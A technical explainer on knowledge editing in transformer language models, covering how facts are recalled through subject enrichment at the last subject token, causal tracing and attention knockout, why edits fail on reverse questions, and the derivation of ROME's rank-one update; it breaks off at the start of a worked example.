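# Why weight edits to a language model work only when the subject is named: fact recall, reverse questions and two-way editing

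## How a language model holds a fact and how an edit to it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a competent model gives "Paris" most of the probability. Training on a large body of text taught the model this fact by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is a set of methods for changing one such fact without training the model again. After a good edit, the model might complete the same words with "Rome", while the rest of its behaviour stays as it was.

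Many edits work only when the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, names the subject of the edit. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but may well answer "Paris" when asked where the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair is. This happens because of the order in which a model processes a sentence and the part of the network that the edit changes.

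### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises all the vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Much of the work on editing began with two models that are small by present standards. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

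Each layer adds two things to the hidden state that enters it. Meng, Bau and colleagues, who introduced the editor ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), use $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The change that this layer makes is

$$h_i^{(l)} - h_i^{(l-1)} = m_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

Attention contributes $a$, and the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward layer) contributes $m$. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text and copies across a mixture in those proportions. The MLP layer transforms the vector at one position and adds the result back at the same position, with no access to the others. Attention is therefore the only channel between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues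 (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The prediction comes from the hidden state at the last position in the top layer, so anything that the model has computed about the Eiffel Tower at the word "Tower" has to travel by attention to the end of the prompt.

GPT-2, GPT-J and most of their successors are left-to-right (autoregressive) models, which learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. A mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero so that the model can't see the tokens it is supposed to predict. In a sentence that begins "The Eiffel Tower", the hidden state at "Tower" is therefore the same whether the next words are "is located in" or "opened to visitors in", so the model cannot have singled out the tower's location by then. "Tower" is the last subject token, the first position with access to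 the whole name, and ROME and related editing methods use it to identify the subject. In the prompt "The most famous tower in Rome is the", no position has access to the name "Eiffel Tower" until the model itself produces it.

### A fact as a triple, a matrix as a memory

Researchers who edit language models represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. Researchers usually conclude that a model holds a fact if it supplies the right object for several such prompts. A forward question gives the subject and asks for the object, while a reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject. Both questions test the same triple, but the model has to continue different text.

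Where in the weights a fact might sit is a harder matter. An influential proposal came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer contains two matrices of weights, $K$ and $V$, and if one leaves out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where $f$ is a simple function that, in the basic design, replaces negative numbers with zero. The first multiplication compares $x$ with each row of $K$ and gives one coefficient per row, larger for a better match. The second adds up the rows of $V$, each weighted by its coefficient. Rows of $K$ thus act as keys, which respond to patterns in the text, and rows of $V$ as the values that go with them. One key in their illustration responds to text about a stretch of time that ends in "a", and its value favours "while"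 as the next word.

To test this reading, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in each layer, drew 160 keys at random, and gave graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The link from keys to values was looser. Even in the upper layers, the word a value favoured most was the next word of its key's top passage at most about 3.5 per cent of the time, although chance would give 0.0004 per cent. A typical input also activates hundreds of pairs per layer, and the layer's output is usually a blend that matches none of them. The idea that each pair stores one fact is therefore too simple. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also cites researchers who doubt that MLP neurons "store" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

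Editing methods use a variant of this idea. Meng and colleagues treat the whole output matrix, the second of the two, as the memory, rather than single rows. For editing, the key is the entire vector that enters this matrix, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns.

A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have three, which stand for "Paris", "Rome" and "landmark", and take the matrix

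$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0). Multiplying $W$ by it returns the first column, (3, 0, 1), whose entries mean strongly Paris, not at all Rome, and a landmark. If the Colosseum's key is (0, 1), the matrix returns (0, 3, 1). One matrix therefore holds both facts, and each value carries several attributes of its subject. A key of (0.8, 0.2), which is mostly like the tower's, returns the mixture (2.4, 0.6, 1), and a key of (0, 0) returns (0, 0, 0). The output for a new key depends on how much that key overlaps with the stored ones. Real keys and values have thousands of entries, and training produces a $W$ that fits a very large number of pairs only approximately, with $Wk \approx v$.

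### What an edit changes, and why anyone makes one

In this picture, updating the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome means changing $W$ so that the tower's key returns a different value. A weight edit changes a small part of the model's weights in this way to alter one fact or a batch of facts. ROME does this with a single correction to one matrix, called a rank-one update.

One reason to edit a model is that facts change after it is trained, as when a footballer changes clubs. A model may also have learned a fact wrong, or may reproduce private or harmful text that its owner wants removed, and retraining is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues accordingly distinguish inserting a new fact, modifying an old one and erasing one. Researchers also edit models to find out how they work. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to test a hypothesis about where facts are stored, reasoning that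 if rewriting one place changes a fact, that place matters to the fact. They did not offer ROME as a tool for large-scale updates, and they warned that direct editing could also be used to plant misinformation.

Most experiments deliberately install false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. An unedited model gives the false object ("Rome") a low probability, so if the model answers with it after the edit, it is unlikely to be drawing on what it learned before.

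*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts editing methods by whether they change the model's weights. Fine-tuning, the simplest method, continues ordinary training on the new fact, sometimes in only one layer. Locate-then-edit methods identify the layers that matter for recalling facts, then compute a change to the weights there. They include ROME, MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once, and the more recent AlphaEdit. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network to turn an edit request into a weight change. External-memory methods leave the original model unchanged. SERAC, for example, keeps a list of edits and uses a classifier to check whether a new question falls under one of them. If it does, the question goes to a small separate model. In-context editing also keeps the weights fixed and puts the new fact in the prompt. IKE, the best-known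 example, adds demonstrations of when to use the new fact and when to keep the old answer.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Nearly every paper on editing reports three scores. As an example, one edit replaces (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) with (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). The test prompts here follow *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which uses London instead of Rome.

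Efficacy measures whether the edit holds on its own prompt, so the model should now complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". Generalisation measures whether the edit also holds when the prompt is paraphrased, as in "What is the location of the Eiffel Tower?" Locality, called specificity in some papers, measures whether facts outside the edit stay the same, so the model should still answer "Paris" to "Where is the Louvre?" The Louvre is a hard test because it shares both the relation and the old object with the edited fact, and a clumsy edit changes such neighbouring facts too. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 edits, with about two paraphrases for each and usually ten prompts about neighbouring subjects.

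Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Xu and colleagues count a success only if the new object is the model's top answer. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count one if the new object is more probable than the old one, which is easier to achieve because a model could prefer Rome to Paris and still rank "Europe" above both. Most tests also have the model continue a bare sentence, whereas a user would ask a chatbot a question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, object that this format suppresses recent chat models' growing ability to combine separate facts by reasoning before they answer.

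The bigger gap in testing when an edit reaches beyond its own wording is in what counts as generalisation. Yao and colleagues observe that most paraphrases reword the relation and keep the subject unchanged. A model can therefore score very well on generalisation without ever being tested on a question that leaves out the words "Eiffel Tower".

### Five kinds of question about one edit

Telling the cases apart requires a wider set of queries. The first four rows below apply to the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the last applies to one that makes Paris the capital of England.

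| Query | Example | Answer if the edit holds throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Rome |
| Paraphrase | "Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
| Another relation of the same subject | "The main building material of the Eiffel Tower is" | iron, as before |
| Description of the subject | "The iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair is in the city of" | Rome |
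| Reverse question | "What is the capital of England?" | Paris |

An edit to one fact about a subject should leave some of the subject's other relations unchanged and alter others. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, after which the model should still name the same mother. But if an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, the league he plays in may also change, and so may the country he lives in. A tester has to work out whether the edit should change the answer to each question before marking an answer wrong.

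A prompt can describe the subject instead of naming it. Cohen and colleagues ask for the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince, and Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, replaces Jeff Bezos with "founder of Amazon". Such prompts require more of the model than a paraphrase does, since they contain none of the name's tokens and the model has to get from the description to the person before the edited fact can apply. An alias is an intermediate case, since "Prince Roger Nelson" still names Prince and "ping pang" still names table tennis, but in different tokens from the ones the editor used.

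The reverse question is the hardest to write, because many relations have no good one. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "What is in Rome?" still has thousands of correct answers, including "the Colosseum". Yao and colleagues kept only relations that can be reversed in a question, mostly family ties. One of their edits changes the father of Nebaioth, a son of Ishmael in the Bible, from Ishmael to Babur, and the reverse question is "Who is the son of Babur?" Left-to-right models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often cannot get from B to A either, a failure known as the reversal curse, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the editing method is at fault.

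## How a model recalls who owns Beats Music

Without any edits, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both complete the forward prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the company that owned this music streaming service. An edit changes the weights at one point along the route from "Beats Music" to "Apple", so it won't affect questions that the model answers by another route.

Researchers map such routes by damaging or blocking one part of the computation as the model runs and measuring how much the probability of the right answer falls.

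### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the experimenter records every hidden state as the model processes the prompt normally. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise obscures which landmark the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less probable. The third run repeats the corruption, but the experimenter restores the recorded clean state at one token and one layer, and the later layers continue from there.

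Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right object in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one hidden state $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

A large indirect effect means that this one state, among many damaged ones, is enough to bring back a good part of the answer.

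Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring single states helped in two places. The first was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is expected because the model is about to produce its prediction there. The second was the last subject token ("le", the end of "Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of this recovery came from the MLP layers. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention's recovered 1.6.

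A state could have a large effect because it already contains the fact, or because later MLP layers use it to look the fact up. To tell which, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so it had depended on the MLP layers above them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, evidently because the lookup was already complete. Freezing attention instead did not cause this loss in the lowest layers.

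From this they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector representing the subject and output remembered properties of it, that these properties add up at the last subject token, and that attention in high layers then copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Blocking attention at chosen layers

Causal tracing locates information but does not show when it travels to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues measured that with a method they call attention knockout, on 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J does. The mask $M$ that hides later tokens works by adding minus infinity to their attention scores, which gives them weight zero. Attention knockout hides chosen earlier tokens in the same way, by setting

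$$M_{rc}^{(l),j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

so that position $r$ receives nothing directly from position $c$ in layer $l$. They blocked a band of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer may already have crossed in an earlier one.

With $r$ as the last position, they blocked the subject's tokens in some runs and all the other tokens in others. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. A separate analysis of how sensitive the output is to each position fits this order. On the Beats Music prompt, "owned" affects the output only in the first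 few layers, while "Beats Music" affects it until deep in the network.

Part of the 60 per cent drop is unrelated to fact recall. GPT-style models rely heavily on the first token in a text, and in many of these prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked the subject but left the first position open, the drop was up to 40 per cent. The two flows still occurred in the same order.

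They also blocked every subject position except one. When the last subject token stayed open, GPT-2 XL usually answered as before. When it was blocked, the probability of that answer typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. For Beats Music, this means that nearly all the information the model uses from the name at the end of the prompt is available at "Music".

### What gathers at "Music"

Researchers can see what a hidden state contains by treating it as the final state and checking which words it would predict. Geva and colleagues took the top 50 words at each layer and measured what share appear in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, after removing common words. They call this share the attributes rate. The rate at the last subject token climbs through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, far above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the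 prompt.

In GPT-2 XL, the state at the end of "iPod Classic" yields words such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini" at layer 25, and at layer 35 they include "iPod", "Bluetooth", "Apple" and "iPhone". Geva and colleagues call this accumulation subject enrichment. The tokens' starting vectors explain little of it, since even the best token in a name scores 19.3 per cent on average, and an average over the name's tokens scores 4.1 per cent.

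The knockouts show that MLP layers do most of the enriching. Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 per cent. For Beats Music, one of layer 20's main contributions at the last subject token comes from a row of weights that favours "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". The researchers found this by inspecting examples by hand and did not measure how common such rows are. Reading words off intermediate states is only an approximation, and a poorer one in early layers, so the attributes rate may rise partly because the reading becomes more accurate. But the rise is too steep and too specific to the last subject token for this to explain all of it.

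### Picking out "Apple"

By this point, the state at "Music" encodes dozens of associations with Beats Music, and the state at the end of the prompt encodes that the relation is ownership. Geva and colleagues identified the top word in the update that attention adds to the last position at each layer. That word matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. For updates from MLP layers, the figures were 31.3 and 41 per cent. Attention heads therefore do most of the attribute extraction, but for 23 to 32 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, no single attention layer's update had the answer as its top word.

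The heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. At extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words suggested by the subject's state. Extraction fell from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5 per cent without the non-subject tokens.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the attention heads need the enriched subject or could take the answer from some simpler trace of the name. They gave the upper attention layers the subject's state from after layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20, and extraction fell by up to half. Doing the same with the other tokens did much less harm, so the subject needs more layers of processing than the relation words, which are ready early.

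The attention heads themselves store some of the knowledge. For 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some head link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, for instance, links "iPod" to "Apple". An editor that writes only to MLP layers does not change these links.

### A store with the subject as its index

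The mask hides later tokens, so the MLP layers at "Music" do their lookup without access to the question, which is why they retrieve so many attributes at once. In key-value terms, the key represents Beats Music, and "Apple" is part of the value.

A reverse question, such as "The music streaming service owned by Apple is", names Apple, so enrichment collects what training has attached to Apple. The model can answer "Beats Music" only if that is included. It does not use the lookup that turned "Beats Music" into "Apple", because no position in the prompt holds a vector for Beats Music. The model may well answer correctly, since plenty of text mentions Beats Music while discussing Apple, but it then relies on a separate entry under "Apple". Changing the entry under "Beats Music" does not change the entry under "Apple".

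The argument from the mask applies only to prompts that name the subject first. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the state at "Music" could already depend on "owner". Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that the subject's information reached the last position in the same layers for both orders. The model still seems to go through the usual enrichment, even when it could start retrieving the owner at once.

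Attention heads are also less one-directional than MLP layers appear to be. The strongest links in one layer-43 head of GPT-2 XL include both Illinois to Chicago and Chicago to Illinois, and both Finland to Finnish and Finnish to Finland. These links connect single words that often occur together, without specifying how the words are related, and are unlikely to help with a rarer pair such as Apple and Beats Music.

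### Several heads, each with part of the answer

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) looks more closely at extraction, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. It splits each attention head's output by the token it came from and measures how much each part raises or lowers the score of each possible next word. Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer's score from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. Relation heads do the opposite, and mixed heads draw on both. MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of a whole class of suitable answers.

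For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the subject is associated with France, Paris and iron, and the relation with France, China and Pakistan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads add 2 points to each word on the first list and the relation heads add 2 to each word on the second. France ends with 4 points and the other listed words with 2, so the combined scores give the right answer, which neither set of heads could single out alone.

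The output of subject heads does not depend on the question. A head that specialises in sports still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads likewise do not depend on the subject, and replacing their output with their output for a different subject did not hurt performance on average. The description of a relation "querying" an enriched subject is therefore somewhat too simple, since part of the answer comes from contributions that are independent of each other. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten, so the heads they found may fall into clearer categories than those behind harder facts.

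They also connect their circuit with the failure of reverse questions. Each part of the circuit runs one way, from enriched subject to object, so training on "A is B" strengthens the path from A to B but need not strengthen one from B to A. They add that many models use separate tables for reading words in and writing them out, so "Apple" has different representations as an input and as an output. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 uses a single table for both. They call the evidence from their circuit indirect and suggestive.

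Some heads may carry the subject itself instead of one of its attributes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) follows prompts about capitals through GPT-2 small and identifies two heads, in the tenth and eleventh of its 12 layers, that attend mostly to the country's name and move it to the last position. Part of the step from country to capital would then happen there. The model still looks up the fact by its subject, since the heads move the country's name. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) covers questions with several right answers, as many reverse questions have, and finds a similar sequence, with early MLP layers acting at the subject, followed by middle-layer attention and then late MLP layers at the last position.

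### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Later models differ from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in size, training and many details of design, but *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the accumulation of subject information at the last subject token as the standard picture. There is good evidence across model families that the information accumulates at that token, but the evidence about which component is responsible, and in which layers, is more mixed.

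Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the large effect that Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at the same token had a large effect too, sometimes larger than that of the MLP layers. They then froze the most influential layers at their corrupted values and measured how much of the restoring effect disappeared:

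| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP layers as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test, because attention can carry information around a frozen layer. They preferred to zero out five layers at a time and count how many subject-related words the model still produced. In that test, early attention mattered in Qwen. They conclude that Qwen models store a large share of their facts in early attention layers and that editors should target those layers.

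The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Early attention at the last subject token also carries information from "Beats" to "Music", so a model without it may fail because it can no longer represent the full name. Results also vary within model families. Llama-3.2-3B behaved like Qwen in the zeroing test, GPT-2 Large relied partly on early attention, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

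Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how many layers a model needs to process the subject. For 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, they froze the subject's state at one layer and passed it unchanged to all the higher ones. The earliest layer at which freezing preserved the right answer averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, so enrichment ends early in these models too. They then searched for the smallest set of layers that preserved the answer when every other layer received the states of a different subject. The sets contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen. In 79 per cent of the Qwen cases and 33 per cent of the Llama cases, the set skipped at least one layer.

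For more than 80 per cent of the facts in each model, the search also found a different set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network. It is unclear whether a model ever uses these spare paths without intervention. The finished state alone was often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers only that state and replaced the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of the prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. Information about the subject evidently reaches the end of the prompt at several depths. Word order made no clear difference, although they had few prompts in one of the two orders.

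Context before the subject can change the information a model collects at the subject's last token. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Blocking attention to the year hurt recall in the early and middle layers when it was blocked from the subject's tokens, and from the middle layers on when it was blocked from the last position. Blocking attention from the relation's tokens to the year had little effect.

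They next took the state at the end of "Ronaldo" from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the score of the first year's club, lowered that of the second year's, and barely changed those of his other clubs. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other people, reproduced at most a quarter of the shift. Earlier words can therefore tune the subject's state to a particular year, so the state is not a fixed list of attributes. Changing the relation, in contrast, changed which attention heads read that state. The model still looks up the fact at the subject's last token, using a key that reflects both the name and the words before it.

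The order in which the last position receives its information varies more across models. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country lies in, and separated the part of the final state that specifies the request from the part that holds the answer. In Qwen, the request begins to influence later layers while the answer is still forming. In Gemma, the two stages partly overlap. In Llama, they found no sustained range of layers where changing the request had an effect. Their task has only three possible answers and their "request" is the country, so it is only a loose test of the sequence from Geva and colleagues.

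Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer limited support from Gemma-2-2B. They edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris and compared its internal features before and after. The features that disappeared were mostly at the last position of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25 of 26, where a late readout of the old answer would appear.

### Choosing a layer to edit

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on tracing results averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether tracing, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, also shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited each fact with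 ROME at several layers and compared how well each edit worked with the fact's tracing effect at that layer.

The tracing effect was nearly unrelated to the success of an edit. The correlation between them was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, including layers where the tracing effect was small.

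Those high scores leave little variation for tracing to explain, which weakens the result somewhat. But Hase and colleagues also tried tasks and editing methods whose scores varied more, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noised subject. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. They suggest that a model could store a fact in many layers and happen to use only some of them, so an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. A successful edit at a layer is therefore no evidence that the fact was there before. Meng and colleagues had relied partly on successful edits to infer where facts are stored.

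Later work on text models mostly agrees. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3 12B at every layer and found that using one fixed layer per model and dataset works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each edit. On the WikiBio dataset with GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each edit, 0.83 with the fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. For Gemma the figures were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68. They chose the fixed layer by its score on the test edits, which inflates its result, though layers chosen on other data also did well. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found by trial that editing layer 1 works best in Llama-3.

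Tracing a single fact also gives unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Moir* (2026) finds that the peak in Qwen3 moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after the extra training that turns the model into a chat assistant.

Some studies do find a link between tracing and editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, edits worked better at the layers and words where tracing effects were higher. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that tracing and editing scores are closely correlated across the layers of one masked diffusion model (0.98) but much less so in another (0.33).

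Hochman and colleagues suggest a reason for the mismatch. If the subject has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, wherever the fact is stored. The spare paths they describe make this explanation more plausible.

The dispute is about the layer, but the subject's role as index depends on the token position. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token. They note that ROME works better on average when applied at that token than at others, though they would want that tested fact by fact too.

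## How one weight update moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome

ROME edits a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of 48, near the centre of the MLP effects they found by causal tracing. The edit needs a key that represents the Eiffel Tower, a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and a change to the matrix that makes the key return the value. The formula for that change also gives the share of the edit that any other prompt receives, which is large for prompts that name the tower and small for most others.

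### A key for the tower and a value for Rome

ROME reads the key, written $k_*$, at the last subject token, "Tower". The words after the name cannot affect it, but the words before it can, so "Last summer we climbed the Eiffel Tower" gives a somewhat different key from "The Eiffel Tower" alone. To make the key less dependent on any one opening, ROME samples random texts $x_j$ of up to ten tokens from the model, puts each in front of the subject $s$, and averages the results:

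$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last subject token. Without the averaging, ROME's overall score on CounterFact, which combines efficacy, generalisation and locality, falls slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer texts, or more of them, adds almost nothing.

To find the value, ROME runs the model on the edit prompt and replaces the MLP layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$. It then adjusts $z$ in small steps to reduce

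$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

where $P$ stands for the original model's probabilities, $P_z$ for its probabilities with $z$ in place, $o^*$ for the new object, $p$ for the edit prompt and $p'$ for the words "The Eiffel Tower is a". The first term shrinks as "Rome" becomes more probable. The second measures how far $z$ shifts the model's prediction after "The Eiffel Tower is a", and so discourages a value that turns the tower into something else. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights. Its result is the new value, $v_*$.

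The edit encodes location only in $v_*$, because the key represents the tower independently of any question about it. After the edit, the model retrieves the same new value for every question that names the tower, including questions about its height or builder.

### The smallest change that stores the pair

Let $W$ be the output matrix, let the columns of $K$ be the keys of everything the layer already stores, and let the columns of $V$ be their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. They then look for a new matrix $W'$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly:

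$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The standard method for a problem with a constraint is to introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the condition on the old matrix and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, or $W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the update is

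$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added matrix is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, which makes this a rank-one update. Every column of the matrix is a multiple of $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the old.

The matrix $C$ is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, which measures how large these keys tend to be in each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. Multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change the edit, because the constant cancels out of the formula. One estimate works for every edit to that layer, and an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

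### Trigger strength

Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + a(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad a(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The number $a(k)$ is the trigger strength of the key $k$. For the edited key it equals 1, so the old value cancels and the layer returns $v_*$. For a key with trigger strength 0, the layer's output doesn't change. Other keys receive a fraction of the shift. The layer multiplies by $W'$ at every token of every text. The shift always points in the same direction, and its size depends only on how much the token's key overlaps with the tower's.

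*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same coefficient and interprets it geometrically. Multiplying keys by $C^{-1/2}$, called whitening, rescales them so that ordinary keys spread equally in every direction. The trigger strength is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. If two subjects' whitened keys are perpendicular, editing one does not affect the other.

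There is another way to see what ROME's formula achieves. Because $W$ was already the best fit, the extra error that the edit causes on the stored pairs is

$$\|v_* - Wk_*\|^2 \sum_i a(k_i)^2$$

where the sum runs over all the ordinary keys. Of all the updates that return $v_*$ for the tower's key, ROME's makes this sum smallest. The method is designed to give other keys as little trigger strength as possible, and the keys at the word "Rome" are among them.

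### A worked example

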